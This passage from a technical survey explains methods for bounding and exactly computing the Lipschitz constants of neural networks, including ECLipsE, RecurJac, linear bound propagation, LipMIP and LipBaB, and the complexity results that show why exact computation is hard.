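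For the ramp network, ‖W₁W₁ᵀ‖ is 2, so λ₁ is 1/2. The ellipsoid then has a half-axis of √2 in the direction (1, 1) and one of 1 in the direction (1, −1). The output layer responds only to the second direction, which it stretches by √2, so the bound is 1.41. Raising λ₁ towards 1 would shrink the half-axis in the direction (1, −1) to 1/√2 and lower the bound to 1. The other half-axis would grow without limit, but this would not affect the bound because the output layer cancels changes in that direction. ECLipsE-Fast does not find this solution because it chooses λ₁ without using W₂.

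Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that computation grows as nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast, where n is the depth and m is the layer width. Doubling the depth therefore only doubles the computation, but wide layers still require a lot of it. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis* adds that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth.

### Closed-form bounds

In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) observed that the recursion gives a valid bound for any positive weights that keep every Mᵢ positive definite, so a poor choice among these can only loosen the bound. They proposed four formulas for the weights. Let Fᵢ = WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, the matrix whose norm ECLipsE-Fast uses.

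- ECLipsE-SN sets every weight in the layer to c/‖Fᵢ‖, where c is any number between 0 and 2. Setting c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast.
- ECLipsE-GC sets each neuron's weight to c divided by the sum of the absolute values in its row of Fᵢ. This avoids computing a spectral norm to choose the weights.
- ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows and columns of Fᵢ before taking these sums.
- ECLipsE-Shift treats the diagonal of Fᵢ exactly and applies a spectral norm only to the rest.

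For the ramp network, ECLipsE-SN gives √(2/c), which is 1.41 at c = 1 and 1.0025 at c = 1.99. For other networks, a large c can loosen the bound. For relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1), ECLipsE-SN gives 3.46 at c = 1, its best value of 3.24 at about c = 1.38, and 14.3 at c = 1.99, which is more than three times the product bound of 4.5.

Syed and Hu therefore recommend trying several values of c with all four formulas and keeping the smallest result, since every result is a valid bound. In their tests, c = 1.3 improved the ECLipsE-SN bound on small MNIST networks but made it worse on deep random ones. The best of the four formulas also varied, and its bound was typically 3% to 9% below that of ECLipsE-Fast.

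### Using a limited input region

All these bounds are global, so they have to allow for slopes that may never occur near a particular input. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, adapted the recursion to a ball around one input. At each layer the algorithm

1. takes the square root of each diagonal entry of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, which bounds how fast the value received by the corresponding neuron can change with the network's input
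2. multiplies this rate by the radius of the ball to get a range around the neuron's value at the centre
3. finds the smallest and largest slope of the activation function over that range
4. uses these slopes in the inequalities to choose the weights and compute Mᵢ.

A ReLU's slope is 1 if its input range is entirely positive and 0 if that range is entirely negative. Only neurons whose input range includes zero need the full slope interval from 0 to 1. The procedure is sound because the first layer's ranges do not depend on any slopes, and each later layer's ranges depend only on bounds already proved.

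For the ramp network on the interval from 1.5 to 2.5, both neurons are certainly on. The hidden layer is then linear, and the algorithm merges it with the output layer by multiplying their weights. This gives 1 − 1 = 0, the exact local constant. For relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1) on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the first neuron is certainly on and the second may be on or off. The slope lies between −2 and 1, and the best choice of weights gives the exact local constant of 2. The global bound was 3 because it allowed the second neuron to be on while the first was off, which the slope ranges now exclude.

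Xu and Sivaranjani offer an accurate version with one weight per neuron, a faster one with one weight per layer, and a closed-form version that needs no solver. The closed-form version requires every slope range to start or end at 0, so it widens an exact slope of 1 to the range from 0 to 1. On the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, this raises the ramp network's bound from 1 to 1.41. Merging linear layers avoids this increase only if every neuron in the layer has a known slope.

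Exact slopes can also cause numerical problems. The best weight for a neuron with a known slope has no upper limit, so a solver may return a huge value that disrupts later steps. The algorithm solves for the other weights first, then gives such neurons a moderately large weight. It also checks whether each solver result satisfies the matrix inequality and switches to a simpler version if it doesn't.

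The published slope formula for tanh is wrong when the input range contains zero, because it takes the largest slope from whichever end of the range is closer to zero. For the range from −1 to 2 it gives 0.42, but the largest slope is 1, at zero. A program that used the formula as written could issue a false guarantee, even though the general rule in step 3 is correct.

Local slopes help more when the ball is small. If no ReLU switches inside the ball, the network is linear there and merging the layers gives the exact Jacobian. As the ball grows, more of the ReLUs' input ranges include zero. Loose bounds in early layers widen these ranges further, and the local bound moves back towards the global one. On a 30-layer network with leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope instead of 0 for negative inputs, the accurate version's bound fell sharply once the radius shrank to 1/25. With the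 version that uses one weight per layer, a sharp drop required a radius of 1/125.

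## Local bounds from the range of the Jacobian over a region

To bound a network's Lipschitz constant over a region, one can find a range for each entry of the Jacobian that holds throughout the region, then take the largest norm these ranges allow. This is more direct than semidefinite programming, which bounds the constant without computing a Jacobian. If the region is convex and the ranges cover every Clarke Jacobian in it, the result is a sound upper bound.

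The procedure has three steps:

1. Bound the value that each neuron receives over the region.
2. Use these ranges to mark each ReLU as on, off or undecided.
3. Multiply the slopes and weights together with the chain rule, and keep track of the range of each product.

### The range of each neuron's input

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to carry out step 1. When the input to the ramp function lies between −0.5 and 1.5, the first neuron receives a value in the same range and the second receives a value between −1.5 and 0.5. After the relu, these ranges become [0, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], so the computed output range is [−0.5, 1.5], while the true range is [0, 1]. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x.

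Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, preserve this dependence with a method called Fast-Lin. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

u/(u − l) × z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the relu graph, and the lower line is parallel to it. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives bounds that are linear in the network's input, and the maximum of a linear function over a box or ball has a simple formula. For the ramp function, the lines have slope 0.75 for one relu and 0.25 for the other. The output lies between 0.5x − 0.125 and 0.5x + 0.625, so it is between −0.375 and 1.375.

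Shi and colleagues point out that the lower line is valid with any slope from 0 to 1 if it passes through the origin, so it does not have to be parallel to the upper line. A program can therefore choose the slope that gives the tightest output bound. For the ramp function, the best slopes narrow the range to −0.125 to 1.125.

### From neuron ranges to Jacobian ranges

As in Xu and Sivaranjani's local method, a ReLU has a known slope if its input range has only one sign. If the range includes both signs, the ReLU is undecided and its slope may be anything from 0 to 1.

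Let Jᵢ be the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to the values entering layer i. The last layer has no relu, so Jₙ = Wₙ. Going backwards from there, the chain rule is

Jᵢ = Jᵢ₊₁ Dᵢ Wᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the diagonal matrix of the slopes in layer i. The final result, J₁, is the Jacobian of the whole network. At a single point, this rule gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian if the network is in Jordan and Dimakis's general position. Otherwise it may add further matrices, which can only loosen the bound.

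Between 2 and 3, both neurons of the ramp function are on, so the slope is 1 − 1 = 0 and the bound of 0 is exact. Between −0.5 and 1.5, both neurons are undecided. If their slopes are d₁ and d₂, the Jacobian is d₁ − d₂, and interval arithmetic places it between −1 and 1. The resulting Lipschitz bound of 1 is exact, even though interval arithmetic, like SeqLip, includes the impossible case in which only the second neuron is on. For relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1) on the same region, interval arithmetic places the Jacobian d₁ − 3d₂ between −3 and 1. The impossible case gives the −3, which raises the bound to 3, while the true constant is 2.

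These ranges can be used to bound the Jacobian's norm by replacing each entry with its largest possible absolute value and taking the norm of the resulting matrix. This works best for maximum norms, which depend only on the absolute values of the entries. For these norms, the bound never exceeds the product bound, because each Jacobian entry is a sum over paths through the network, and the product bound is at least as large as the sum of the absolute weights of all paths to any one output.

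With Euclidean norms, replacing the Jacobian's entries with their absolute values can loosen the bound even if every entry is known exactly. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has spectral norm of about 1.41, but the matrix of its absolute values has spectral norm 2.

### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

For a network with one hidden layer, the last layer's weights are fixed, so the worst slope for each undecided neuron is easy to find. In deeper networks, Jᵢ₊₁ is uncertain, so Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues introduced together with Fast-Lin, computes a range for each entry layer by layer and multiplies the ranges.

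This can combine values that never occur together. Consider

relu(relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1) − 0.5)

for x between 0.5 and 1.5. The first inner neuron is on. Let d be the slope of the second inner neuron and p that of the outer relu, both undecided. The network's slope is p − 3pd. Working backwards from the output, Fast-Lip finds that p lies between 0 and 1 and −3p between −3 and 0. It then gives the slope a range of −3 to 1. But reaching −3 would require p to be 0 in one term and 1 in the other.

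*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) avoids this error when the sign of an entry is known. Since −3p is never positive, the term −3pd is smallest at d = 1 and largest at d = 0, whatever the value of p. To find the lower bound, RecurJac sets d to 1 and merges the neuron into the neighbouring weights. The slope becomes p × (1 − 3) = −2p, which is at least −2. Setting d to 0 gives an upper bound of 1. The Lipschitz bound is therefore 2, which is exact. Merging leaves a shallower network, and RecurJac repeats the procedure on it. This takes at most n times as much computation as Fast-Lip for a network of n layers.

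Fast-Lip would also have found the exact bound here by working forwards from the input. But working forwards requires a separate calculation for each input, and an image classifier has far more inputs than outputs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network, the backward version of RecurJac took 10.5 seconds, while the forward versions took at least an hour.

RecurJac also handles max-pooling, by rewriting it with ReLUs:

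max(a, b) = relu(a − b) + relu(b) − relu(−b).

Larger pooling windows need several such steps.

Zhang and colleagues also show how to get a larger certified radius from local bounds. If L(t) bounds the Lipschitz constant over the ball of radius t, then the function changes by at most

∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt

between the centre and any point at distance R. This is never more than R × L(R), because L(t) grows with t. Consider again the ramp classifier with score f(x) − 0.5, at x = 3. Both neurons are on for t up to 2, so L(t) is 0 there, and after that it is 1. The integral reaches the score of 0.5 at R = 2.5, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko's rule certified only 2. For real networks, Zhang and colleagues bound the integral from above by adding up 30 steps.

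Fast-Lin can certify a radius without a Lipschitz bound by directly bounding the gap between two class scores. On an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, Weng and colleagues certified an average maximum-norm radius of 0.022 with Fast-Lin and 0.012 with Fast-Lip. Jacobian ranges are more useful when the rate of change itself matters, for example to prove that an output always rises with a particular input.

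### Linear bounds for the backward pass

RecurJac still uses plain intervals when the sign of an entry is unknown. To see the cost, apply the ramp function twice. Since f(x) already lies between 0 and 1, f(f(x)) equals f(x) and has Lipschitz constant 1. With maximum norms, its product bound is 4. Between −0.5 and 1.5, the ranges from Fast-Lin leave all four neurons undecided. Let d₁ and d₂ be the slopes in the first hidden layer, and p and q those in the second. The network's slope is

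(p − q)d₁ + (q − p)d₂.

Both p − q and q − p lie between −1 and 1. RecurJac therefore lets each term range from −1 to 1 and returns a bound of 2. But the slope also equals (p − q)(d₁ − d₂), which cannot exceed 1 in absolute value.

Shi and colleagues fix this by treating the backward pass as a second computation graph attached to the network. The original graph computes the neuron values from x. The backward graph starts from Wₙ, multiplies by slopes and weights, and ends with the norm of J₁. The slopes depend on the neuron values, which connects the two graphs. Linear bound propagation, the technique behind Fast-Lin, then also works on the backward graph if each nonlinear operation has linear bounds.

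One such operation multiplies a Jacobian entry J by an undecided slope d. Suppose J lies between L and U. Since d is between 0 and 1, the product Jd lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). If J cannot be negative, this means 0 ≤ Jd ≤ J, and if it cannot be positive, J ≤ Jd ≤ 0. These bounds are already linear. If J may have either sign, the upper limit max(J, 0) is just relu(J), and the line joining the ends of its graph lies above it. The lower limit is the same shape turned upside down, so

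L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ Jd ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

Shi and colleagues prove that no other valid straight line is as tight at any point between L and U. RecurJac instead uses the constants L and U, which enclose twice the area.

For the double ramp, L is −1 and U is 1, so each product is at most half its entry plus 1/2. Adding the two products gives

(p − q)/2 + 1/2 + (q − p)/2 + 1/2 = 1.

The uncertain entries cancel because the bounds still contain them. The same argument gives a lower bound of −1, so the Lipschitz bound is 1, which is exact.

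Shi and colleagues' method would give the same results as RecurJac for the same slope ranges if it used constants whenever the sign of J is unknown. RecurJac uses constants even for neurons that are known to be on, where Jd equals J and no approximation is needed. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, on a small two-layer network, RecurJac's bound was still slightly lower (15.45 versus 16.00), possibly because the two programs started from different neuron ranges.

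The other nonlinear operation is the absolute value in the maximum norm. Its graph is V-shaped, so the line joining its ends is again an upper bound:

|J| ≤ |L| + (|U| − |L|)(J − L)/(U − L).

On a region where the relu is undecided, the function −x₁ + 2x₂ + 3 relu(x₁ − x₂) has gradient entries 3d − 1 and 2 − 3d, where d is the relu's derivative. Both entries lie between −1 and 2. Replacing each by its largest absolute value, 2, gives an ℓ1 norm of 4. With the linear bound, the absolute value of each entry J is at most 1 + (J + 1)/3. The two entries always add up to 1, so their bounds add up to 3, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

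To bound a whole network, the algorithm starts from the norm and replaces the absolute values with linear functions of J₁. It then rewrites these in terms of J₂, J₃ and so on, until it reaches the known matrix Wₙ. It finds the limits L and U for each layer by running the same process, starting from that layer's Jacobian.

Shi and colleagues built their code on auto_LiRPA and alpha-beta-CROWN, two tools for neural network verification, so it can process convolutions directly. The original RecurJac program needs convolutions written out as ordinary weight matrices. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes Shi and colleagues' method as nearly as tight as exact solvers while scaling to larger networks, but the bounds can be compared with exact values only on very small networks. Shi and colleagues say that networks with tens of convolutional layers remain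 difficult, and that their bounds may be much looser in the Euclidean norm.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound reduces the remaining error by splitting an undecided neuron into two cases, on and off. It bounds each case separately and keeps the larger bound.

Suppose that two first-layer neurons with input weight 1 are undecided, and the Jacobian entries above them are p − q and p + q − 1, where p and q are undecided slopes. The linear bounds on the network's slope are −1.5 and 1.5. The entries become p and p − 1 if q = 0, and p − 1 and p if q = 1. In both cases their signs are known, and the network's slope lies between −1 and 1. Splitting on q therefore lowers the Lipschitz bound from 1.5 to 1.

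Shi and colleagues repeatedly split the cases with the loosest bounds. To choose which neuron to split, they compute the area between each neuron's two bounding lines, (U − L)²/2, and multiply it by the neuron's weight in the final bound. The program can stop at any time, because the largest bound among the current cases is always valid.

Splitting neurons in this way does not always give the exact constant. For relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1) between −0.5 and 1.5, one of the four cases is impossible: the first neuron is off and the second is on, with slope −3. In the algorithm as Shi and colleagues describe it, a split leaves the ranges of the other neurons unchanged, so this case remains and the bound stays at 3. Splitting the region at x = 1 and recomputing the ranges removes the case. The slope is then between 0 and 1 on the left and −2 on the right, so the bound is 2. LipBaB and *ExLipBaB* (2026)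 split the input space into smaller and smaller pieces to find the exact constant.

Branching helps less when more neurons are undecided. Each split settles one neuron but doubles the number of cases, so with 1,024 cases, about ten neurons are settled in each. That is half the undecided neurons if there are 20, but only 1% if there are 1,000. On MNIST, a minute of branching reduced Shi and colleagues' average bound by 42% for a network with 20 neurons per hidden layer, but by only 0.3% for a convolutional network with about 9,000 hidden neurons.

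Larger regions have the same effect because they leave more neurons undecided. For a three-layer network with 16 inputs, the bound without branching was 15.5 at radius 0.01, 17.5 at radius 0.1 and 40.3 at radius 0.2. The bound at 0.01 was already exact, so branching could not improve it. At radius 0.2, a minute of branching lowered the bound to 32.7. LipSDP's global bound, converted to the maximum norm, was 27.3, lower than both local bounds at that radius.

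### Smooth activation functions

The same approach works for tanh and sigmoid if each neuron's slope range is computed from its input range. Both functions are steepest at zero and flatten away from it. If the input range includes zero, the largest slope is at zero and the smallest is at the endpoint farther from zero. Otherwise, the extreme slopes are at the two endpoints. Zhang and colleagues use this rule for all sigmoid-shaped functions. The linear bounds on Jd also apply, with the slope range in place of [0, 1].

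Smooth activation functions such as tanh have no regions of constant slope. Splitting a tanh neuron's input range in two narrows the range of slopes, but the slope still varies within each piece, so the bound becomes exact only in the limit as the pieces shrink to zero width.

A single range per neuron also ignores how the slope varies with the input. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, keep this information by bounding the slope itself with two lines. The chain rule then multiplies two varying quantities, a and b. If their smallest possible values are a₀ and b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, and so

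ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.

The largest possible values of both quantities give another lower bound, and combining the smallest value of one with the largest of the other gives two upper bounds. These bounds are known as McCormick inequalities. Shi and colleagues' upper line for Jd is a weighted average of the two upper bounds, with weights that make d cancel. Vertovec and colleagues keep both quantities and give the two inequalities equal weight. They work through the layers to get bounds on each Jacobian entry that are linear in x.

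Vertovec and colleagues use these bounds to check control barrier functions, which can prove that a physical system will stay within a safe set of states. The proof requires a condition on the gradient to hold throughout a region. They divide the region into simplices, which generalise triangles to any dimension, and split a simplex across its longest edge if the bounds are not enough to decide whether the condition holds there. Verifying one tanh network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal, a general solver for nonlinear arithmetic. The hardest case required about three million simplices and 36 minutes. The approach suits systems with few state variables, because the number of simplices can grow very quickly with the dimension.

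### Dual numbers and static analysis

Another group of methods comes from static analysis, which proves properties of a program without running it on every input. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, combine intervals with dual numbers. As *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) explains, a dual number has the form a + bε, where a is a value and b carries its derivative. The rule ε² = 0 turns ordinary multiplication into the product rule:

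(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε.

A dual number has the form a + bε, where ε² = 0, so running a program that computes f on x + ε returns f(x) + f′(x)ε. Laurel and colleagues replace a and b with intervals, and they prove in their appendix that the intervals produced by the rules for sums and products still contain every Clarke Jacobian in the region.

For the ramp function between −0.5 and 1.5, the input is [−0.5, 1.5] + 1ε. The two relus return [0, 1.5] + [0, 1]ε and [0, 0.5] + [0, 1]ε. Subtracting the second from the first gives [−0.5, 1.5] + [−1, 1]ε, so a single forward pass produces the same ranges as plain intervals.

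The advantage is that the program can include steps before the network. Laurel and colleagues used their tool, DeepJ, to analyse how a network responds to rotation, haze and changes in contrast. For rotation, a bound on the derivative with respect to the angle limits how fast the class scores can change as the picture turns. A bound over all pixel changes would also cover many alterations that no rotation can produce. For general pixel changes, however, a forward method has to track a separate derivative for every pixel.

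Later versions replace intervals with more precise sets. *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation* (Laurel, Yang et al., 2022) uses zonotopes, which express each quantity as a linear combination of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. With shared unknowns, x − x is exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives a range twice as wide as that of x. The resulting Lipschitz bounds were up to 11,850 times tighter than those of the best interval-based tool. *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian et al., 2023) bounds common combinations of operations together instead of one at a time, which gave bounds up to a further 2,750 times tighter than zonotopes on the largest convolutional network tested. Errors in the older methods multiply quickly from layer to layer, which probably explains much of these improvements.

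## Exact computation and why it is hard

For relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1), splitting on neurons left the bound at 3 because it counted one of the four on/off combinations that no input produces. An exact method has to rule out such combinations by checking whether any input produces them. LipMIP does this with an integer program, and LipBaB by dividing the input region. Both can take exponential time, and complexity theory gives good reason to think every exact method takes exponential time on some networks.

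### LipMIP

A mixed-integer program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Jordan and Dimakis encoded a network's forward pass, its backward pass and the norm of the resulting gradient as one such program. A standard solver then searches for the input with the largest gradient norm.

Each hidden unit gets a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If bound propagation places the unit's input z between l < 0 and u > 0, two inequalities tie a to z:

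l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua.

Setting a = 1 forces z ≥ 0, and setting a = 0 forces z ≤ 0. The paper's appendix prints different limits, which can exclude valid inputs. For the ramp function between −0.5 and 1.5, those limits exclude every input.

The other difficulty is multiplication. The forward pass multiplies z by a to get relu(z), and the backward pass multiplies Jacobian entries by a. If an entry J lies between L and U, its product y with a satisfies

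La ≤ y ≤ Ua and J − U(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ J − L(1 − a).

Vertovec and colleagues use these McCormick inequalities as approximations, but here they are exact because a can only be 0 or 1. They force y = J when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The weights and biases are already linear, and the absolute values and maxima in the norm can be written with relus.

For relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1) between −0.5 and 1.5, the slope is a₁ − 3a₂, and the constraints are

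−0.5(1 − a₁) ≤ x ≤ 1.5a₁ and −1.5(1 − a₂) ≤ x − 1 ≤ 0.5a₂.

The combination a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1 would require both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1, so the program excludes it. The remaining slopes are 0, 1 and −2, so the exact Lipschitz constant is 2.

LipMIP measures input changes in the maximum norm or the 1-norm (the sum of absolute values), because linear constraints can express both. The Euclidean norm involves squares and would need another kind of program. For networks with several outputs, the output weights are also variables in the program. Jordan and Dimakis define an output norm for classifiers so that a single run gives a Lipschitz constant that holds for the difference between any two class scores.

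The result is exact only if the network is in general position. When z is exactly 0, both values of a satisfy the constraints, so the program allows every combination of on and off for the units that switch at that input. In general position, 2ᵏ linear regions meet wherever k units switch, and each combination corresponds to one of them. In the rewritten identity, 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), two units switch at x = 0 but only two regions meet there. LipMIP can treat both units as off at that point, so it returns 2 instead of 1. The extra combinations can only raise the maximum, so the answer is still a valid upper bound.

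Stopping the solver early also gives a valid upper bound. The solver first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This adds candidates and removes none, so the maximum can't fall. In the example, the slope could then be as low as −2.33, at x = 1 with a₁ = 2/3 and a₂ = 1. Next, the solver splits the problem into two cases, a₁ = 0 and a₁ = 1. The lowest slopes become −1 and −2, so the bound drops from 2.33 to 2. Whenever the solver stops, the constant cannot exceed the largest bound among the cases still open. Jordan and Dimakis call the version without splitting LipLP.

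### LipBaB

Bhowmick and colleagues use branch and bound on the input region. Each subproblem consists of a set of linear inequalities that describe a piece of the region, and a list that marks each neuron as on, off or undecided. LipBaB works as follows:

1. Mark the neurons for the whole region and compute an upper bound from the range of each Jacobian entry, much as Fast-Lip does.
2. Take the subproblem with the largest upper bound and pick an undecided neuron in the earliest layer that has one.
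3. Cut the piece in two where that neuron switches, and discard either half if a linear program finds it empty.
4. Mark any other neurons that the cut has settled, and compute new upper bounds.
5. Stop when the subproblem with the largest bound has no undecided neurons.

Step 3 works because the activation pattern of every earlier layer is already fixed. This makes the network linear up to the chosen neuron, so the cut is a flat surface in the input space.

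In the running example, the initial bound is 3. LipBaB first cuts at x = 0. For x < 0, both neurons are off, so the slope is 0. For x > 0, the slope lies between −2 and 1, so the bound is 2. A second cut, at x = 1, gives slopes of 1 and −2. The piece with slope −2 has the largest bound and no undecided neurons, so 2 is the exact Lipschitz constant.

Once a piece has no undecided neurons, LipBaB only has to compute the norm of one known matrix, so it works for the Euclidean norm as well as the two norms that LipMIP covers. It can also compute the global constant by starting with no limits on the input and every neuron undecided. Its pieces exclude their boundaries, so it never evaluates a slope at a kink, and it correctly returns 1 for the rewritten identity.

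If the region contains p linear pieces, LipBaB creates at most 2p − 1 subproblems. The example has three pieces and needs five subproblems. Usually the number is far smaller, because LipBaB never splits parts of the region whose upper bound is below the final answer. Like LipMIP, it can also stop early. Because the linear-programming solver has a small tolerance, it may occasionally accept an empty piece, which can make the answer too high but not too low.

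*ExLipBaB* extends the method to other piecewise-linear operations, such as max-pooling and sorting activations, by cutting the region into one part for each linear piece of the operation. It also starts with a lower bound from sampled gradients. In a test on a small ReLU network, this bound greatly reduced the number of subproblems in memory but not the number of steps. This is expected because the algorithm must process every subproblem whose upper bound exceeds the true constant, whatever the lower bound.

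### NP-hardness

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

Scaman and Virmaux showed that computing the exact Euclidean constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, which have a single hidden layer. With a third layer, even approximating the constant to within any factor is NP-hard. This is because it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer network g is ever positive, and applying a relu to its output gives a three-layer network, relu(g). If g is never positive, relu(g) is 0 everywhere and has Lipschitz constant 0. Otherwise, apart from the trivial case where g is constant, relu(g) has a positive Lipschitz constant. Any such approximation must distinguish these cases. So unless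 P = NP, every sound polynomial-time method must return a positive bound for some network whose output never changes.

Jordan and Dimakis proved a related result by translating graphs into networks. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and finding the largest one is among the hardest problems to approximate. Their network has one input and one neuron in the second hidden layer for each vertex. A vertex's neuron is active only if the vertex's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1, so the neurons of two neighbouring vertices are never active together. Each active neuron adds 1 to the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The Lipschitz constant for the maximum norm is therefore the size of the largest independent set. For three vertices in a row, the largest independent set consists of the two ends, the gradient where both their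 neurons are active is (1/2, −1, 1/2), and the constant is 2.

Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Jordan and Dimakis proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of every network with d inputs to within a factor of d^(1−c), for any fixed c > 0. Their result covers the maximum norm and the 1-norm.

Deciding whether a number is a valid upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is coNP-complete. A lower bound has a short proof, which is an input where the gradient is at least that large. But valid upper bounds all have short proofs only if NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

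### Few inputs

These results apply when the number of inputs can grow, but networks that control machines may have only a few. With d inputs and n neurons in each hidden layer, an ℓ-layer network has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and a program can list them and compare their slopes. For 1,000 neurons in a single hidden layer, the maximum is 500,501 regions with two inputs and about 2.7 × 10²³ with ten. Listing the regions takes polynomial time for any fixed d and depth, but the exponent grows with d.

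A better algorithm would confine the effect of d to a separate factor. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time

g(d) × Nᶜ,

where N is the size of the network's description, g is any function and c is a constant that does not depend on d. A problem is W[1]-hard in d if an algorithm of this kind would give one for every problem in a class called W[1]. This class includes the search for k vertices in a graph that are all connected to each other (a clique), with k in the role of d. Researchers have found no such algorithm for cliques and widely believe that none exists. In plain terms, W[1]-hardness means that the power of N almost certainly has to grow with d.

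*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even for two-layer networks. For three-layer networks, approximating it to within any factor is also W[1]-hard. Adding more layers places the exact problem at higher levels of a hierarchy that starts with W[1]. If the depth can grow, the problem is NP-hard even when the number of inputs is fixed.

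The proofs by Froese and colleagues build on a network with k inputs that detects a clique in a graph whose vertices have k colours. Each vertex gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. The network's output rises by 1 for each input that equals the number of a vertex of the matching colour, and by 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum equals that of two vertices joined by an edge. The output reaches its highest possible value, k + k(k − 1)/2, only if the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour. Earlier NP-hardness proofs put no limit on the number of inputs, while this construction needs only k. Its basic version concerns the largest output, and the proofs adapt it to the Lipschitz constant.

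### Zonotopes and convex networks

These proofs rely on having both positive and negative output weights, so that neurons can cancel each other. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are non-negative, which makes the function convex and some problems much easier. For example, finding the smallest output takes polynomial time. In 2025 it was an open question whether the Lipschitz constant also becomes easy to compute when there are few inputs.

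For two layers, the problem has a geometric form. Consider

f(x) = relu(2x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ + 3x₂).

The weight vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 3). Depending on which neurons are on, the gradient takes each of the values (0, 0), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4), which are the corners of a parallelogram. With more neurons, the gradients are the corners of a zonotope, the set of all sums of the weight vectors with each multiplied by a number from 0 to 1. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the distance from the origin to the farthest corner, which is 5 here.

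In general, the task is to choose the subset of weight vectors with the longest sum. This subset may leave some vectors out. If the second vector were (−1, −3), it would have length 3.16 alone but only 2.24 when added to the first. Biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant of a convex two-layer network, so they can be left out.

The constant also equals the largest value of f over all inputs of length at most 1. Since f is convex, it reaches this value at an extreme point of that set, and the number of extreme points depends on the norm:

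- For the 1-norm, the set has 2d corners. In the example, the largest value is f(0, 1) = 4.
- For the maximum norm, it is a cube with 2ᵈ corners, and the largest value is f(1, 1) = 7.
- For the Euclidean norm, every point on the surface is extreme. The largest value is f(0.6, 0.8) = 5.

The 1-norm constant can be computed in polynomial time. Computing the maximum-norm constant is fixed-parameter tractable in d, because 2ᵈ is a separate factor in the running time. For the Euclidean norm, there is no finite list of points to check.

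In August 2026, several groups showed that this case is hard. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves W[1]-hardness for every p-norm with rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, including the Euclidean norm (p = 2). It lists three independent proofs by others, one of which came from an AI pipeline and covers the Euclidean norm. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) also treats the Euclidean norm and shows that the problem is NP-complete as well.

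The proofs all use the roundness of the norm. A two-dimensional zonotope can be a polygon with its corners on a circle. The corners are the only points farthest from the centre, so maximising the distance means choosing one corner. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana use such polygons to choose vertices and edges in a graph. Further coordinates test whether the choices are consistent by adding two vectors of length 1, whose sum has squared length 4 only if they are equal. The total distance reaches its maximum only if all the choices are consistent.

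### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Several of these papers also give lower bounds on running time that rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with a machine-checked proof. Apart from a polynomial factor, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm as 2 to the power of a constant times

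n log log n / √(log n).

This eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. The hardness results depend on different assumptions, so the refutation affects them differently.

| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm for the exact constant with two layers (Scaman and Virmaux) | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| No approximation within d^(1−c) with three layers (Jordan and Dimakis) | Stated under the hypothesis, but P ≠ NP is enough | Stands with the weaker assumption |
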